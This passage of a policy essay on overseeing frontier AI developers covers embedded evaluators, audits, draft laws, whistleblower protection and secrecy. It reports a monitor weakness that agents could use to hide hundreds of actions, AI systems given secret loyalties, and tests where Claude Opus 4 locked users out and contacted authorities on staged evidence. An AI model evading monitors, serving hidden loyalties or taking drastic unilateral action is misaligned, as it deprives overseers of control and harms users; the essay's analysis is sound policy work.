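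Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker terms than it gives METR. UA.News describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank inspector works for an agency that can fine or close the bank. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Even a regulator's inspectors may not get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

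OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers worked on devices that never left the building, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Two people found this in three weeks, which is good evidence that embedded evaluators are worth having. But the public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this.

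In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the people who control them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will have six weeks to examine the company's own tests of its models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

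In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing.

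OpenAI calls this a first phase, and some of its caution is understandable. CNA notes that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to rivals, and the same few nonprofits work for several companies. But METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and got only one training run. A company that chooses which questions an evaluator may ask can prevent the findings it fears most without censoring a report.

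### An auditor that reports to the board

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to put controls on the training of their models, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Görgen reports that, according to Zuckerberg, this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. At Meta, an auditor who found something alarming would therefore report it to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

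The accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it also risks a lawsuit from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceiving consumers.

The FTC has more power over the companies than the auditors do, because it can demand documents and go to court. In autumn 2026 it was investigating possible harms from AI across the industry. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the accord and revealed the investigation the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to a new Super Intelligence Force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. The president can also dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will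 under the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, which concerned the FTC itself. The FTC may still investigate thoroughly, but it will probably not pursue a company much further than the president wants.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and the reporting of incidents. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. No government agency would oversee the AI companies' version.

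### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its law SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028, which is a long wait given how fast the industry moves. It builds on laws in California and New York that require developers of large models to have plans for preventing a catastrophe, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) explains.

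Audits required by law can also fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on soot and dust, when 59% actually did. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring soot and dust is much easier than judging whether an AI system is deceptive, so a bad AI auditor would be harder to catch.

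Two California bills from 2025 addressed the market for auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and would give certified developers some protection in court. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but the certifiers would compete for their business, so the state would have to withdraw approval from lax certifiers. Neither bill would assign auditors at random or pay them from a common fund, which seem to have been important parts of the remedy in Gujarat.

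The European Commission can do more than any of these auditors. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and obtain access to source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

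No American president can dismiss the European Commission's officials, so the Commission is unusually independent of the governments most likely to ally with a developer. But its powers mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and development before that point. A company in California that kept its best system for itself would largely escape these powers. The Commission also has to consider that a company might withdraw its products from Europe, or that the American government might retaliate.

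### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress its own draft of a federal law. The company confirmed this. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the framework behind the draft covers only developers that train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion a year. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review these developers, who could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

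CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could suspend an AI model under the proposed bill. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

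Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks these rules would make a dangerous company very hard to stop. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the department's expertise. Each order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Suspending a model for a year would therefore take nine orders in a row. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each hearing, and the hearings were independent, it would have about a 39% chance of winning all nine. The hearings wouldn't be fully independent, since the same judge might hear much the same evidence, but each would give the company another chance to win.

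Wiblin also doubts that the word "imminent" covers the worst risks. He thinks a court might not apply it to a 10% chance of human extinction next year, even though that amounts to about 800 million expected deaths.

The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, overriding most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another clause lists halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting mistake leaves the clause disconnected from the part of the bill that overrides state law. States are already trying to use that power. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. California also sued in November, citing 80 incidents in which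 it says OpenAI lost control of its systems.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi quotes. He said the draft put ideas the company had published in June into legal language, took its thresholds from existing Californian law, and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so a court should apply a meaningful standard and guard against abuse, but the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise that part. He also pointed out that the draft lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model. Even thezvi calls this a big improvement, and it would close the gap that the European rules leave open.

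Outside experts disagree about how bad the draft is. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "pretty reasonable", but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. He notes that a hostile president could most easily abuse the draft's weakest parts. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the draft would leave people less protected than they are now, because courts can already order a company to stop something dangerous.

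Anthropic has good reason to fear a president who wants to punish it. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the administration used export controls to force the suspension, and Cimino says the draft bill leaves those controls in place. A president could therefore use them again to punish Anthropic, while a conscientious official worried about a reckless developer would have to meet the bill's much higher standard.

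Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court too. Suppose the Commerce Secretary would bring a justified case 60% of the time, and each of ten attorneys general would do so 20% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one of them brings it rises from 60% to about 96%. Some attorneys general would also bring bad cases, perhaps to win votes, but the judge could throw those out. Letting them petition would protect the public from a passive or compromised secretary without giving the president any new power over the company.

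### What Congress could do next

Congress has passed none of these proposals. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, the talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

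In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. An earlier draft by Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte shows what a stricter law might contain. Licensed auditors would examine the largest developers every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft would also have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI.

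AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in early December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills and eleven short of the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto.

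A congressional investigation doesn't need the president's signature. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and make executives testify. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a single committee for AI, though some of the chairs who would lose authority to it seem unenthusiastic. The Church Committee's record suggests such a committee could learn a lot about unreleased models if it had enough staff who understood them. It could publish its findings and give a court or a state attorney general the evidence to act, but it couldn't order a company to stop using a model.

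### When the government joins the company

If only the executive branch supervised AI companies, a president could more easily strike the kind of deal that worries the forecaster nonplus. The president could offer to drop an investigation of a company in return for private use of its best system, and the officials who should notice would work for him.

An episode at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows how far a president may go to protect a company's leader. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, which they had done by 23 November. Nvidia's directors gave way within days,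 as OpenAI's had in 2023, but this time the pressure came from the government. We don't know what Trump wanted from Huang, if anything, and Nvidia makes chips, not frontier models. But a chief executive who owes his job to the president will find it hard to refuse him.

The government has also pushed companies to go faster. Austin reports that in September Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. A company that wanted to pause a dangerous project might therefore need protection from the government.

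Wiblin concludes that the worst arrangement would be to give control of AI companies to the people who already control the armed forces and the intelligence services. He would leave more of the oversight to states such as California, which have almost no military power. Trump objects that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. It is also awkward for voters in Ohio if officials in California decide how safe the country's AI must be. Both problems are real, but a company can usually comply with several sets of rules by following the strictest.

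### Dividing access to AI

Governments will use advanced AI as well as regulate it, so it also matters which parts of the government have it. If only the president's staff had the best systems, they could write orders, legal opinions and cover stories faster than Congress or the courts could read them. In their paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing AI capabilities among several independent institutions and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

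Senate staff investigating CIA torture had more than six million pages to read. At two minutes a page, this would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one person. A committee with a capable AI system could search the whole collection in days and find documents that contradicted the agency's public statements. The system would have to run on the committee's own computers, because the CIA searched the computers that Senate staff used during that inquiry. Congress would also need a contract that the president couldn't cancel and a version of the system as good as the one the executive uses. This would fit the limits the Supreme Court set in *Bowsher*, because Congress would be using AI to investigate, not to carry out the law.

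Courts could benefit from AI in the same way. A judge on the surveillance court could have a system compare every claim in a wiretap application with the FBI's file. AI would make access to the file more valuable, but she would first need the right to see it, which the judges who approved the Carter Page applications lacked.

If Congress, the courts and the executive all bought their systems from one company, an insider at that company could give all of them the same secret loyalty. Using several suppliers can reduce this danger, but it can also increase it. Suppose an army buys equal shares of its AI from three suppliers, and each has an independent 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty to the same plotter. If the plotter needs the systems from at least two suppliers, his chance of getting them is 2.8%, compared with 10% when the army has one supplier. But if the systems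 from any one supplier are enough to seize the capital, his chance rises to about 27%. An army with several suppliers would therefore have to make sure that no single supplier's systems controlled enough force to win before the others could respond.

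## Leaks, whistleblowers and resignations

Boards, inspectors and committees have to find out things that an institution's employees already know. Any of those employees can tell an outsider, so a secret gets harder to keep as more people know it.

### How many people can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), built a simple model of this. N people know the secret, and each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, through a deliberate leak or a blunder. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this number as the average rate of exposures per year and assumes that they happen at random moments. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

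L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that did come out and assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. His lowest estimate comes from PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected internet users' communications until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret and assumed it had lasted six years, which makes p about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American public health doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI gives a figure about sixty times higher.

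If p is 4 in a million, a secret that 100,000 people hold for ten years has about a 96% chance of coming out. With 1,000 holders the chance is about 4%, and with 50 it is 0.2%. Grimes was mostly interested in large groups, because he wanted to show that nobody could have faked the moon landings, which he thought would have required all 411,000 people who worked for NASA to keep quiet. But his figures also imply that a group as small as 125 could keep a secret for a century with only a 5% chance of exposure.

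Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a mistake in his curves for secrets whose holders die or leave. The original curves showed the chance of exposure falling as people died, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. The formula above assumes a constant number of holders, so the correction doesn't affect it. But the formula oddly caps the yearly rate at 1, so the chance of exposure within one year can't exceed 63%, even if a billion people know the secret.

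### Why the figures are rough

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objects that Grimes estimated p only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the true p could be far lower. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimate, but thinks his generous assumptions elsewhere more than offset it.

Those assumptions are certainly generous. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, p would be about 4 in 10,000. A secret known to 1,000 people would then have a 96% chance of coming out within ten years, and one known to 50 would have an 18% chance. So one error makes p too high, another makes it too low, and we don't know which is larger. A reader commenting on the paper in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values "completely unsupportable", which seems fair if they are used for forecasting.

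The model also assumes that people decide independently. Suppose instead that half of all institutions inspire such loyalty or fear that nobody ever talks, while in the other half p is 8 in a million. The average is still 4 in a million, but a secret with 100,000 holders has about a 50% chance of coming out in ten years, down from 96%. Adding more people makes no difference in the institutions where nobody talks.

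Hagen's best point is that exposure doesn't guarantee belief. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported this and Congress looked into it, but not much happened. Most people also ignored two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who revealed part of what the agency was doing before Snowden brought documents. The Tuskegee doctors had even published their results in medical journals. A group of Black professionals, including an employee of the health service that ran the study, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

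The model still implies that a secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it, and AI can greatly reduce the number who need to know. If a secret project that needs 1,000 people replaces 950 of them with AI systems, its risk of a leak over ten years falls from about 4% to 0.2%. The real fall would probably be larger, because the leaders would keep the fifty people they trusted most. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that a group of about this size, a few dozen people, would make the crucial decisions in a secret AGI project.

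However, AI systems may leave better evidence than officials who plot in person, because each order given to an AI system stays on record unless somebody deletes it. One disaffected engineer with access to the logs could prove a great deal, as the stolen tape did in Peru.

### Whether leaking is a legitimate check

American classification rules are a strong argument for leaking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, the rules give no weight to informed public debate and let officials classify a document even when the benefits of releasing it plainly outweigh the harm. The government commonly classifies documents that describe its own unlawful conduct. Citizens who wait for their official release may wait decades.

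Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, agrees that the official checks are weak but distrusts leaks as a remedy. In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he worries that leakers are unaccountable. A leaker decides alone what the country should know, though nobody elected her to do so. She may have seen only part of the file, and she may have a grudge or a political aim. If she stays anonymous, the journalist who publishes her story will protect her name, and nobody can question her about what she saw or why she leaked it. Sagar would accept a leak if it gives strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, reveals no more than necessary, and comes from someone willing to be identified.

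That last condition is fair in principle but hard to meet. Drake complained through official channels before he spoke to a reporter. The government charged him with ten felonies, and the case ended when he pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanour. Few people will put their names to a disclosure if they expect the same treatment, so the rule would stop many justified leaks along with the malicious ones.

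Governments tolerate many leaks. As of 2013, the United States had brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in its history, according to the abstract quoted in beSpacific's *The Leaky Leviathan*. David Pozen, in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), attributes this to the interests of senior officials, who also leak. They use leaks to test a policy, send a message to a foreign government or damage a rival in another department. They also plant stories with the press, which readers would dismiss as propaganda if every unauthorised leaker went to prison. Pozen concludes that important officials "share overlapping interests in maintaining a permissive culture" (quoted in FAS's *Leaks*).

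Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, thinks the government has been "unable and unwilling" to stop leaks because of legal and technical obstacles and the public's strong feelings about secrecy. The record of prosecutions partly supports him. A brief from the American Constitution Society (ACS, 2017) notes that Barack Obama's administration prosecuted more leakers than all previous administrations combined. By then investigators could search email and telephone records, which suggests that earlier governments often let leakers go because they couldn't find them. But the total was tiny compared with the number of leaks, which fits Pozen's account.

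If Pozen is even partly right, the leaks that governments tolerate are a poor check on the people at the top, because those people benefit from the leaks. His account also depends on there being many officials with competing aims. A small group whose members agreed with each other and used AI systems as staff would have less need to plant stories and fewer rivals who might plant them.

### OpenAI's leaving terms

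AI companies can't usually send a leaker to prison for criticising them, but they can threaten people financially. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. If he refused, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused, and kept the shares because OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

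The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed. An outsider who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had little to complain about. Once the terms were public, their silence was almost no evidence of that, because the agreement could explain it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared were still legal.

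Sayidali and colleagues also describe a case from January 2026 that shows how hard retaliation is to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may decide that objecting is too risky either way.

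### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which also makes developers publish safety plans, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation. But the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and the danger must meet a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

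Suppose an engineer finds that her company's internal AI system has singular loyalty, meaning that it puts the chief executive's orders above the law. Nobody has died, and the company may not have broken any law yet. She would have trouble showing that this was a catastrophic danger as SB 53 defines it, although outsiders would want to know about it early.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit her better. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could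 take their warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. If the company retaliated, they could win their job back, along with twice their lost pay.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill would not pay people for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, can reward people who report securities fraud. Rewards might matter to someone with millions of dollars in shares at stake. But they would also give people a reason to exaggerate, and claims about what an AI system might do are harder to check than a company's accounts. The bill is probably right to stop companies from punishing honest employees before offering rewards.

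The bill has made little progress. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), its official record, shows that the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

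In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said the defence bill's future was also uncertain because the parties disagreed about military spending and Iran. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

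The House has a different version, Trahan and Obernolte's draft, which also contains whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. People who want those protections might also have to accept the draft's three-year freeze on state laws.

Since November 2025, anyone who works with a maker of general-purpose AI models has been able to report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office through an anonymous channel. Since August 2026, the EU's general law on whistleblowers has also protected people who report such breaches. The AI Office can demand documents to follow up a tip. But an engineer in San Francisco who used the channel could not count on European law to protect her job. Her company may also have done nothing that the AI Act forbids, since the Act exempts research on models that are not yet on the market.

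### What staff pressure has changed

Employees have won some arguments with technology companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, Google's work helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some of them resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman in 2023, and in 2024 publicity about the company's terms for departing employees made it drop them.

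Resignations over the direction of the whole company have achieved less, and we know of none that has made a frontier developer stop building more capable systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested.

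Giving up that much money is good evidence that Coxon and Kokotajlo believed what they said, but much weaker evidence that they were right, as with the highest Keeper's death in dath ilan. When speaking means losing that much, the public hears mostly from people who can afford the loss or feel strongly enough to accept it, while others with milder but well-founded doubts stay quiet.

A resignation can also make the company less likely to change. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers have serious worries, and half of those 20 leave in protest. The worried share of the remaining researchers falls from 20% to 11%. Those who left can speak more freely, but they no longer see new evidence, and within a year their knowledge of a fast-moving company will be out of date. Someone who stays may do more good if she can reach an inspector or a reporter safely. The Axios story about unreleased models drew on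 more than two dozen sources and gave Congress information that no public resignation had.

The leaders of Google and OpenAI gave way when they risked losing people they couldn't easily replace. As AI systems replace those people, this pressure will weaken.

### AI systems that refuse or report

One answer is to have the AI systems do what the missing people would have done. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave and makes this argument about refusal. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone do so, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

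In the same document, Anthropic is much more cautious about reporting. It accepts that an AI system might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to an outside authority without permission. For now it wants Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough and because society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

Some evidence supports its caution. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how the model behaved when it had access to email, had instructions to act boldly and came across serious wrongdoing. It sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it reported a drug company for falsifying a clinical trial, but the testers had invented both the company and the trial. A malicious person could stage evidence in the same way to make an AI system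 accuse a rival.

Even an accurate system would produce many false reports if it watched everyone. Suppose one task in a million involves a serious crime, and the system reports 90% of these crimes but also one in 10,000 harmless tasks. Out of 100 million tasks, it would report 90 crimes and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one report in a hundred would be true, and the police would soon stop reading them. Users would also stop trusting a system that might inform on them, and might switch to one that didn't.

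The figures improve if the system reports only on a few powerful people. Suppose it watches orders to military units and changes to the training of AI models, and one in a thousand of these is unlawful. Out of 100,000 orders and changes, it would correctly report 90 and falsely report about 10. Inspectors could investigate all of these reports. These people also have less claim to privacy than an ordinary user, since they hold power over others.

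A mistaken refusal is usually much less harmful than a mistaken report, because the user loses some time and can ask a human to do the job. But if a government depends on AI systems that wrongly refuse a lawful order during an attack, people may die, and every copy may make the same mistake at once. Refusal also depends on the systems recognising the crime. Hagen cites a former Pentagon official who described how planners divided secret operations so that each participant knew only a part. A plotter could likewise give each copy of an AI system a harmless-looking piece of the work.

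A reasonable compromise is for the system to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful and record the refusal in a log that only outside overseers can read. This could work even where the project has good reason to be secret. The system would not have to decide whom to tell, and a false alarm would take up an hour of an inspector's time instead of exposing an innocent person to the police or the press. The people who run the system must not be able to edit the log or quietly retrain the system after it refuses. General Xu's refusal in 1989 became known because other people were there to remember it, but a company could replace a model that refused with one that obeyed, and its customers might not notice.

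## What public disclosure does

Leaks usually come only after something has gone wrong. A society can instead decide in advance what an institution may hide. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant offered a test for making that decision in *Perpetual Peace* (1795).

### Kant's publicity test

Kant thought that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would make it fail. One of his examples is a large state that means to take over any small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this plan, the small states would unite or rival powers would compete for the land, so the plan can succeed only in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical, so nobody has to announce the policy. A policy that passes isn't necessarily right.

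The encyclopedia also raises the awkward case of police who plan to raid the mafia next Tuesday. They can't announce the date, yet the raid isn't unjust. They could announce a general policy of raiding criminals without warning, which would pass the test. But almost any secret passes if its keeper describes it generally enough. The American officials who hid the plutonium experiments could safely have announced a policy of withholding whatever might damage the national interest.

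In a sentence quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant says people oppose such policies because the policies threaten everyone with injustice. The philosopher David Luban's version of the test requires that the opposition be justified. If announcing a policy would defeat it because people have good moral reasons to resist it, the policy is probably unjust. The small states have such reasons, but the mafia doesn't. A company that gave its AI systems a secret loyalty to its chief executive would fail this test, because customers and governments would rightly refuse the systems if they knew. A company that restricts access to its model weights would pass, and companies openly admit to doing so.

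Publicity restrains people only while others can still resist them, so Kant's publicity test is weaker against more powerful rulers. Kant observed that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because he loses nothing by doing so. A group that AI had made impossible to remove could likewise admit to almost anything.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. He judged actions by their effect on total happiness, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that some are right only if they stay secret. An occasional lie may do good, for example, but if everyone accepted such lies, people would tell many more of them. He added that this opinion should stay fairly secret too. An institution that agreed with Sidgwick would therefore deny it, and outsiders couldn't easily distinguish that institution from one that really disagreed.

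### Deciding in public to keep a secret

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it was public. He called this "second order publicity about first order secrecy" (quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, 2018). For example, a parliament can vote openly to let the police use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates.

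Thompson had already worked out conditions for such secrets with Amy Gutmann, another political theorist. Citizens must know about the policy and that its details are secret. They must have a chance to decide beforehand whether it is justified, and to review the details afterwards.

These conditions rule out what political theorists call deep secrets, whose existence the public doesn't know about. They allow shallow secrets, where people know that something is hidden but not what it is. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* defends only the shallow kind. Citizens can authorise a government to act within agreed limits without knowing everything it does, just as they accept laws they have never read. But an order not to look into something can't bind people who have never heard of the order. In dath ilan, the secret was shallow only for the Representatives, who voted for it, because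 the rest of the public didn't know it existed.

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar doubts that these conditions restrain anyone. A government that wanted secret prisons would have to ask citizens to approve them in general. But its officials could say that even discussing the idea would do harm, and only they have the information to judge how much. Poland's government avoided the discussion in a similar way, by refusing to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), Polish leaders saw the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and considered the secrecy necessary. They may have been right about Russia, but Polish citizens had no say in the decision.

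Officials who do give reasons can keep them very general. American intelligence agencies refused for decades to publish even their total budget. Sagar quotes William Colby, a former director of the CIA, who told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and soon lead to details of the agencies' work. In 2007 Congress required the government to publish the total. The government has done so every year since, and the details have mostly stayed secret. As far as anyone can tell, Colby believed his forecast, but nobody could test it until Congress overruled the agencies.

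A later review at least sets a date on which officials must answer. Poland reviews its classified documents every five years. But *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* concedes that late disclosure leaves little chance to put things right. A five-year review would come too late to stop a group that needs only three years to make itself impossible to remove.

### How openness can make people conform

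Publishing even harmless information can lead to worse decisions. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between showing the public what an expert did and showing it how things turned out.

Suppose a health official must choose between two flu vaccines, A and B, before winter. Each is equally likely to be the right one. Half of all officials are able, but neither the public nor the official knows whether she is one of them. An able official's research always points to A when A is right, but is no better than a coin toss when B is right. A less able official's research is always a coin toss. The official wants the public to think she is able.

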